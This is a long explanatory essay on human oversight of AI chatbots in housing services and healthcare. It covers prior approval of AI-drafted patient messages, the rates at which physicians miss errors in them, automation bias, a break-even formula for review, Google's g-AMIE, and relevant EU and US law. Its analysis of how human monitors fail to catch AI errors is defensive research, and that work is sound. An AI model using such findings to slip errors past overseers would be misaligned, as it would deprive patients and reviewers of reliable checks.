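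A chatbot's most likely failure with an appeal is not recognising it as one. People rarely write "I wish to appeal" and more often say that the decision is unfair or that the office lost their payslips, which the chatbot may file as general feedback. The service can record every objection to a decision as an appeal received that day and have an official pick out those that are not appeals. The chatbot can also help with the form, but the claimant has asked for a person to look at the decision again, and a second automated assessment would not meet that request, even if it were accurate.

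People often disclose abuse while asking about something else. For example, a woman might ask how to take her name off a joint tenancy and add that her husband mustn't know. A chatbot following the ordinary procedure might tell her that the service will write to both tenants. Reviewing the conversation later would be too late if her husband had already read the letter. The service needs to stop the ordinary procedure immediately, ask how it can contact her safely, and have a trained person available at any hour to take over the case.

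### The case against requiring a person

Requiring a person has drawbacks for users, most obviously delay. A tenant who writes at six on a Friday evening waits 63 hours for an approver who starts at nine on Monday. If she is evicted that morning, the approved reply comes too late to help her. Prior approval therefore doesn't work for urgent conversations outside office hours. Accuracy checks are still possible, because someone on call can act sooner and a reviewer can read the conversation without holding it up. The case for accountability also stands, because the named person responsible for the service did that part of the job before Friday by deciding what the chatbot may answer.

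Cost is a good reason not to check every conversation, and it can justify having no accuracy checks on minor ones. If an adviser takes three minutes to check a draft, one draft in a hundred contains a serious error, and the adviser catches half of these, the service pays for 200 checks, or ten hours of the adviser's time, for each serious error it stops. That is worth paying for if the error would have lost a tenant her home, but not if it would have lost her a bus fare. The real figures may be better or worse, and the adviser can also introduce errors, so the service has to measure both. Making someone accountable costs less, because one person can answer for thousands of conversations. An organisation that cannot pay even for that person's time should keep its chatbot to conversations in which little can go wrong.

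At night, the alternative to an unsupervised chatbot may be no help at all. A rule that somebody must always be present could lead a small charity to close its chat at five o'clock, which would not protect anyone who needed advice at midnight. This is a serious argument against prior approval and live supervision at night, but it depends on what people would otherwise do. Some would have nobody, while others would ring a national helpline or wait until morning and get a better answer. The organisation also chose its own staffing, so it should show that it could not have shared an on-call adviser with neighbouring services before it says that nobody was available. Staff can still read the night's conversations the next morning, and the person who approved the night service remains responsible for it.

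Some people also speak more freely to a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that software controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose it. Since the belief made the difference, telling users that a supervisor is watching may make some of them hold back, but hiding the supervisor would deceive them. The same applies, though probably less strongly, when someone reviews the conversation the next day.

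This objection is a reason to offer users a person, rather than impose one, in conversations about abuse or debt. The chatbot can tell the user who may read the conversation and when, and it can ask before bringing anyone in unless someone is in immediate danger. The objection also weakens the case for checking accuracy by reading private conversations. It barely affects accountability, because the named person can answer for the service without reading what a particular user wrote.

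### When the software is better than the person

The remaining objection concerns accuracy. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it tested on simulated cases. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the software simulates a panel of clinical experts, who choose what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and revise their working diagnosis as results come in.

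According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system reached the expected diagnosis in 80% of a set of typical emergency department cases, compared with 47% for physicians. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it scored 83%. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them.

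*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives an example of why the method helps. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 model treated the case as a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the simulated panel, the same model included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right for $795. Failing to ask questions was a common fault in the chatbots of 2024, and the better system largely corrected it in this case.

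But the patient in that case was a program with access to the case file, and it reported drinking the sanitiser as soon as it was asked. A real patient might have denied it. The program also made up plausible results for tests that the original case reports did not mention. In the 2025 version, which used only the journal cases, none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find disease where there was none. Nobody had to examine a frightened child, wait for a scanner or persuade a patient to come back. The 2026 comparison used individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not measure treatment or whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes reports no start date.

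Evidence from real hospital records also supports the objection. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency cases at three points between triage and admission. At the early stage, the model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*). The model, a preview of the now-old o1, did better than practising physicians. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients* notes that it worked from written documentation alone, so somebody had already met the patients and chosen what to record.

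Another study found that chatbots are weak at the stage where they usually meet patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models during 2025. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the possible conditions a doctor should consider along the way. The researchers used only 29 standardised cases, and newer systems such as MAI-DxO explicitly keep a list of possible conditions. A hospital should still test the opening questions separately from the final answer. It should also test with patients doing the typing, as the experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues suggests.

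If the emergency result holds up on real patients, physicians would misdiagnose 53 of every 100 and the software 20. A hospital that insisted on physicians' unaided judgement out of respect for its patients would therefore misdiagnose 33 more in every 100. Accuracy would then no longer be a reason to have a physician approve each diagnosis, unless the hospital could show that physician and software together did better than the software alone. The result would also weaken the case for giving every patient a person's judgement first, because many patients would reasonably prefer the right diagnosis.

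The hospital would still be accountable despite this objection, because it would owe the 20 patients with wrong diagnoses an explanation and a correction, as it did the patient on rivaroxaban. But it could let the software diagnose first and guarantee every patient a physician who will reconsider the diagnosis on request.

The diagnostic result is harder to apply to the housing service. A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what the hospital thinks of the patient, but an official's decision about whether hardship justifies an exception to the rules may have no independent correct answer against which to score the software. The service could measure how often the software agrees with officials, but agreement would show only that the software had learned their habits, including the bad ones.

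### Where the law has already decided

Some laws specify where a person must be involved, whatever the answers to the five questions, so an organisation should check them before it starts sorting conversations. Separate laws on disclosure and crisis protocols can also apply.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, comes close to the arrangement in which software acts first and a person steps in on request. It generally forbids organisations from letting software alone make a decision that has legal effects for someone or affects them about as seriously. It makes exceptions where a contract with the person requires such a decision, a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and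 contest the decision.

In the housing service, Article 22 clearly covers an automated refusal. It doesn't cover answers about opening hours, and it probably doesn't cover the chatbot's explanation of a private landlord's eviction notice, although a mistake there could harm the tenant more than a refusal would. The eligibility estimate is harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit agency's automated score is a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if officials simply adopt the chatbot's estimates, the service may be making automated decisions even though an official signs each letter.

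Article 22 may change, as the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when the AI amendments became law in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A provider could therefore comply by adopting any of several positions in the table,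 as long as the oversight matches the risk.

The AI Act is in force, according to EUR-Lex, but Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a year later than planned. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and a lack of assessment bodies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the stand-alone group includes systems that affect access to essential services, so a public authority's eligibility estimator would probably belong there. A city that launches one in early 2027 will have to comply with Article 22 from the first day and with Article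 14 only later, but it would be unwise to buy software without a means of override.

Illinois has left much less to the organisation's judgement. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping records, but must take full responsibility for the results. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They must also review and approve any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan that AI generates.

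The act thus allows prior approval for a treatment plan, but a therapist who lets a chatbot conduct therapy breaks it even if they watch every message live. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act has been in force since 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. A housing chatbot that comforts a distressed tenant is probably outside the act, but a clinic's chatbot that does the same may be covered, because the definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support in a clinical or professional setting.

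The state regulator's announcement of the ban, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), lists protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers among the benefits, so accuracy was not the only motive. Better chatbots would address the concern about harmful replies but not the one about jobs. The ban also does not take into account people who cannot find a therapist at night, so the objection about unmet need applies fully to it.

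US health services face a narrower rule on translation. Under 45 CFR 92.201 (*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in force in the July 2026 eCFR edition), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, technical or non-literal. A hospital therefore needs a translator to review machine-translated discharge instructions, but probably not visiting hours.

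The rule does not say whether the review must happen before the patient reads the text. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* reports that the US health department expects it "as soon as practicable", which may allow urgent translations to be sent before review. The wording also fits documents better than conversations. When a chatbot composes a reply directly in Spanish, there is no English source for a translator to compare it with, and a hospital could argue that no translation took place. That argument would be risky, because the same rule requires language assistance to be accurate, and a patient who reads only Spanish faces the same danger from a wrong dose whether or not the text was translated.

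## Approving messages before they are sent

Most of the evidence on prior approval comes from written replies to patients. Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can message their doctors and nurses. The pandemic increased message volume by 157%, and it has stayed high (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using generative AI to help clinicians with these inboxes (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*).

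Usually, a language model receives the patient's message, often with extracts from the medical record, and drafts a reply. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, and can edit the draft or ignore it and write a new reply. Nothing goes to the patient until the clinician presses "send", so the clinician is a gate by Baum and Laux's test. However, how many errors the clinician catches depends on how well they read the draft.

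### How many errors approvers miss

An early study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, measured how dangerous the drafts were. Researchers at Mass General Brigham had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question, and then draft the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves, then reviewed and edited the drafts without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited. If sent without edits, 7.1% could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% at risk of death, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to get medical care urgently.

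GPT-4 is now several generations old, so 7.1% is a poor estimate for current drafts. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written by hand, and this result may be less dated. Some of this similarity is harmless, since the doctors often kept useful background information, but it also shows how strongly a draft can shape what a doctor sends.

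*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging* (Biro and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft that they could edit before "sending" it (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one answered a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis as though the child had a stomach bug.

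Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) missed each error, according to epocrates. The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Five of the 20 dealt with the child's ketoacidosis, so the most urgent error was among the most often missed.

Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that judged its approvers' attention by the number of edits would have counted those physicians as careful.

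In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Approvers' confidence is therefore weak evidence that they are catching errors.

The study was small, with 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Physicians might take more care with a real child, or less care with the fortieth message of the evening. Because every physician worked from drafts, the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. Errors were also unusually common, at four in 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, approvers who see one faulty draft in 200 may miss an even larger share of the faulty ones.

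### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support software. Inattention contributes to the problem, but even people who look carefully at a case can let a wrong suggestion change what they see in it.

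The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience reduced the errors, but a hospital could not rely on it alone to prevent them.

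A written draft probably adds to the problem. A physician reading a message without one has to ask what could be wrong with the patient, but with a draft on the screen, it is easier to ask whether the draft sounds right. A well-written reply about a stomach bug does sound right. People also tend to take confident, fluent writing as a sign of knowledge, though *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency a plausible concern that none of its studies tested directly. Most of Biro's physicians missed even the misspelled medicine, which should have stood out in a fluent draft.

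There is better evidence that people trust wrong answers when something appears to back them up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did.

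The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers appeared to have a source, so those answers may simply have been more plausible. Still, the pattern matches the danger for the patient on rivaroxaban, whose pharmacist could have found an NHS page that supported the wrong advice.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This was no more common under time pressure, but their errors were larger. The researchers had too little usable data for statistical tests, so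 the result is only suggestive. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with Biro's miss rate.

Hurrying may do more harm with patient messages than with pathology, because a pathologist has the tissue in view, while much of the checking of a message takes place outside the draft. To check when a patient started rivaroxaban, a pharmacist may have to open another screen, and is likely to skip that step when busy. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, which is a reason to show the facts needed to check a draft next to it.

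### When review makes messages better

Approvers can make messages worse as well as better. They might delete a necessary warning to shorten a reply, or replace a correct dose with one they remember wrongly. Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of AI drafts that contain an error
- *m*, the miss rate, or the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer releases with the error still in them
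- *f*, the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils.

Faulty drafts that slip through make up *pm* of all messages. Good drafts make up 1 − *p*, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of them. The share of messages that reach patients with an error is therefore

*pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without review, the share would be *p*. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer repairs more drafts than they spoil, which means that *p*(1 − *m*) must be larger than (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

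*p* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *m*)

Suppose that *m* is 0.70, the middle of the range in Biro's study, and that *f* is 0.01, an illustrative assumption. The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages.

| Draft error rate | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts the reviewer misses | Good drafts the reviewer spoils | Messages with errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 | 49 | 9 | 58 (5.8%) |
| 3.2% | 32 | 22 | 10 | 32 (3.2%) |
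| 1% | 10 | 7 | 10 | 17 (1.7%) |

At a 7% error rate, close to the share of risky drafts in the Mass General Brigham study, review prevents about one error in six. At 1%, it increases the number of errors by about 70%. The break-even point is near 3.2%. As models improve, review at a hospital could therefore go from preventing errors to adding them without any change in the approval procedure.

The calculation assumes that a message is either faulty or not, and that *m* and *f* stay the same regardless of draft quality. The second assumption probably makes review look more effective than it is. If reviewers become less vigilant as drafts improve, *m* will rise as *p* falls. With *m* at 0.90, the break-even point would be 9.1%.

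Some kinds of review work much better. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the remaining errors were all ones reviewers missed, their miss rate was about 12%, and the break-even point would be 1.1% with *f* still at 0.01. Misheard words often produce a sentence that makes no sense, so they are probably easier to spot than good advice given to the wrong patient.

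Chanda and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate all three quantities for a related task. The assistant was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so *p* was 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was wrong in 61 of those 92, so *m* was about 0.66, almost the same as in Biro's study. Their final answer was also wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the assistant was right, so *f* was about 0.10, ten times the value assumed in the table.

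The physicians' final error rate was therefore 17.4%, well below the 29.2% they had reached alone but above the assistant's 12.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled experiments on people working with AI. These physicians had already committed to an answer, and some stuck to a wrong one, so people approving patient messages may add fewer errors. Still, an *f* of 0.01 may be optimistic.

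Errors differ in severity, so counting them is not enough. In the last row of the table, the reviewer repairs three drafts and spoils about ten. Review would still reduce harm overall if the repaired errors were, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the new ones, for instance if the reviewer caught missed emergencies and introduced only clumsy sentences. But a hospital cannot assume that reviewers catch the worst errors, since three-quarters of the physicians in Biro's study missed the child's ketoacidosis.

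The hospital also has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure *p*. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts from Stanford's portal. The researchers chose half of the drafts because an automated checker had flagged them, and the physician was also looking for poor tone and departures from local procedure. A hospital that used 57% for *p* would conclude that review was essential, though many of the errors could not have hurt anyone.

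The formula gives another reason to sort conversations by kind. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 messages are about doses, and 10% of those drafts contain an error, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. Without review, 14.5 messages per 1,000 would contain an error. Reviewing every message would increase that to about 20, because the reviewer would introduce more errors into good drafts than they corrected in bad ones. Reviewing only the messages about doses would reduce it to about 12.

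### Whether drafts save clinicians' time

Health systems introduced drafts mainly to reduce the time clinicians spend on messages. In live use, many clinicians ignored them. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, including one by English and colleagues in which clinicians used 12% of drafts and one by Garcia and colleagues in which they used 20%. In a study by Afshar and colleagues, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

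This looks very different from Biro's simulation, in which more than a third of the physicians sent faulty drafts unchanged. Clinicians in live use may discard the obviously poor drafts, so fewer errors would reach patients. But the drafts they keep would be the ones that look right, and errors in those are harder to notice.

AI-drafted replies have saved clinicians little or no time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time that 162 clinicians spent reading and answering messages, although those surveyed reported less workload and exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, sent longer replies and were no quicker to write them. Researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply, but warned that reviewing and editing could cancel it out (TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages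 save 7% on response times*). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later review that includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also describes the measured savings as inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their load.

In July 2026, Dartmouth announced in *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. The announcement described an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care clinicians. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), provides weaker support for the claim than the announcement suggests. The researchers used 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested drafts on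 three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. They did not measure editing time, which Dartmouth lists as future work.

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much of a draft a clinician would change. Software compared each draft sentence by sentence with a reply a clinician had written. It counted the sentences that matched, those the clinician would have to delete and those the clinician would have to add. From these counts it calculated precision (the share of the draft worth keeping) and recall (the share of the clinician's reply already in the draft), and combined the two into one score. The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as about a quarter less editing.

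The score was also low, at 0.24, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's. Clinicians reply so differently to the same message that even a good draft needs a lot of editing to match what a particular doctor would have said. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the drafts are bad.

The more useful result for safety is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2% and 5%. Some of the gap may come from the study itself, because the researchers had guided many of the clinicians with a list of themes that included such questions. But an example from Dartmouth shows why these questions matter. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to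 her diet, whereas a physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

An approver can easily miss this kind of fault because every sentence in the draft may be reasonable. After further training, Seegmiller and colleagues' models asked about symptoms in 29% of replies and about medication in 20%. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but the clinician then has to approve any question the model asks, the patient has to answer it, and someone has to approve the next reply.

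### Letting the AI ask and the physician advise

Google researchers tried a different approach, letting the AI hold the whole conversation without approval but requiring a physician to approve any resulting advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They call it g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE.

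g-AMIE first asks broad questions about the patient's symptoms, history and medicines. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation. Throughout, it must not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation for their treatment, tests or lifestyle.

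Telling the chatbot not to give advice is a weak safeguard, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and the model is trained to be helpful. In g-AMIE, a second AI agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it could not give a diagnosis.

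After the conversation, a third agent writes a note in a format that doctors already use. The note records what the patient reported, any measurements or examination findings, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. The agent also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and what to do next.

The overseeing physician then opens a screen that Google designed with the help of ten doctors. It shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message but not the conversation, and finishes by releasing the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient waits only for the advice, rather than for every reply as with an ordinary chatbot whose messages need approval.

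To test the system, Vedadi and colleagues commissioned 60 medical scenarios from a laboratory that prepares clinical skills examinations. Trained actors played the patients by text. The same actor played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician in the first years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to collect the history without giving advice, then write the note and the message. Twenty experienced physicians oversaw the cases without knowing who had conducted them, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

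| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct condition listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Cases in which the overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

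The last row matters most for prior approval. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13, so in the formula's terms they spoiled more than they repaired. The raters also thought that the overseers had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

Those figures leave out some of what the overseers contributed. In the examples the researchers read closely, the physicians consistently removed details g-AMIE had invented and improved the follow-up plans. Some overseers also shortened notes in ways the raters may have marked down, since nobody had told either group whether a note was for the patient, the next doctor or the billing office. Edits could also do more harm to g-AMIE's strong diagnoses than to weaker ones. None of this reverses the result on diagnosis. It would be hard to argue from the study that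 the physician's approval made g-AMIE more accurate, although approval still means that a licensed physician has decided what the patient is told.

Overseeing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation, though the comparison is rough because the figure for full consultations came from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, the overseers said that the work took considerable effort.

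The human clinicians' scores are not a fair measure of how well they normally treat patients. Doctors learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and explain it as they go, but here they had to withhold the diagnosis and communicate by text, with no training in the procedure. The overseers were also new to the procedure. They could not send the patient a quick question, so they had to either release the message or ask for another consultation. Practice and a better screen might reduce harmful edits.

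Actors also differ from patients. They know which illness they are playing, they answer when asked, and late advice does not harm them. A hospital that adopted this arrangement would have to find out how long real patients wait for the physician and how many leave before the questions end.

Unlike a chatbot that drafts a reply straight away, a system like g-AMIE could ask the patient on rivaroxaban when her treatment began and show the pharmacist her answer. But she would still need the pharmacist to approve a reply that evening.

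### Making approval more than a click

Researchers have tested several ways to make people rely on AI more carefully, though mostly for diagnoses and treatment decisions. Their results should guide the design of an approval screen, but a hospital will have to check whether they also hold for messages.

The most obvious idea, having the AI explain itself, has a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though some explanations contained errors. A paragraph of reasoning beneath each draft could therefore speed up approval without making it safer.

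Showing sources is more promising, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study improved overall, but the study also suggests that a misleading source can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgment. No group saw the answers without sources, so the study cannot show how much the sources contributed. For a message about a medicine, the screen could show the passage that applies to the patient's dose and stage of treatment instead of a link to a general page. Nobody appears to have compared these two options in an experiment.

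Another option is to show no draft when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised test with 259 clinicians who made decisions about treating patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians who saw wrong predictions made the correct treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 55% when the system withheld those predictions. But withholding predictions also meant that clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated. In a patient portal, an empty reply box might lead a busy clinician to assume that the message was routine, so the system should display a notice explaining why it withheld the draft.

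Withholding drafts also works only if the system can detect when it is unreliable. The chatbots that reported high confidence in every psychiatric emergency they under-triaged would have shown the clinician all of those drafts. For subjects where errors are dangerous, a fixed rule that the clinician writes the reply is safer, though the clinician loses any help from a draft.

The evidence is unclear on whether approvers should think about a reply before seeing the draft, though asking them to do so also seems sensible. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians using AI diagnosed patients more accurately than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first and still missed two-thirds of the assistant's errors. A hospital could ask approvers to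 write down, before opening the draft, the most important thing the reply must contain. This would take only a few seconds each time, but it is untested for patient messages.

A second AI can check the draft before the clinician does. At Stanford, Chen and colleagues gave an AI checker up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent. It found 58% of the specific errors a physician had identified, compared with 29% without the past replies. But 56% of the errors it reported were ones the physician had not marked. Approvers may start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

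AI checkers are particularly bad at detecting what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes and asked AI judges to assess them. When a note contained something added or altered, the judges scored it lower than an intact copy 79% to 94% of the time. When something was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question did not make detection reliable. Performance improved when the AI listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive version of this method flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

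People are not much better at catching omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in Biro's study caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, about the same as for factual errors. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but Bedi's result supports g-AMIE's layout, which puts the conversation next to the note.

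To apply Fox's method to messages, a service could replace "Is this reply correct?" with a few narrower questions, such as whether the reply tells the patient when to seek emergency care and whether it takes account of when treatment began. Either the AI checker or the approver could answer them. In the Mass General Brigham study, the most common reason a draft was dangerous was that it didn't tell the patient to get urgent care, so the first question would address a known failure. Fox and colleagues tested the method on AI judges reading clinical notes, and its effect on human approvers of messages is still unknown.

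Other precautions are supported more by reasoning than by experiments. An approval screen should have no button that releases a whole queue of drafts and no timer that sends them automatically. For a message about rivaroxaban, the software could block the reply until the pharmacist enters the date treatment began. This would make the pharmacist look up the fact the answer depends on, which a box labelled "I have checked this reply" would not. Drafts should also be short, since every unnecessary sentence takes up the approver's attention, and the queue should be small enough that approvers have time to read. The hospital can test whether any of these changes reduces the miss rate by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the approvers miss.

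## Watching a conversation live and taking over

With live supervision, the AI replies without waiting for approval while a person follows the conversation and can stop it or take over. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a switch rather than a gate, so how much the supervisor can still prevent depends on how quickly they notice a bad reply and what the user has done by then.

### A physician watching every chat

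Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used unusually strict supervision when they tried AMIE, the chatbot that g-AMIE builds on, with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE by text between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history. Unlike g-AMIE, it then told them directly which conditions they might have, as something to discuss at the appointment. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to each patient's clinician before the appointment.

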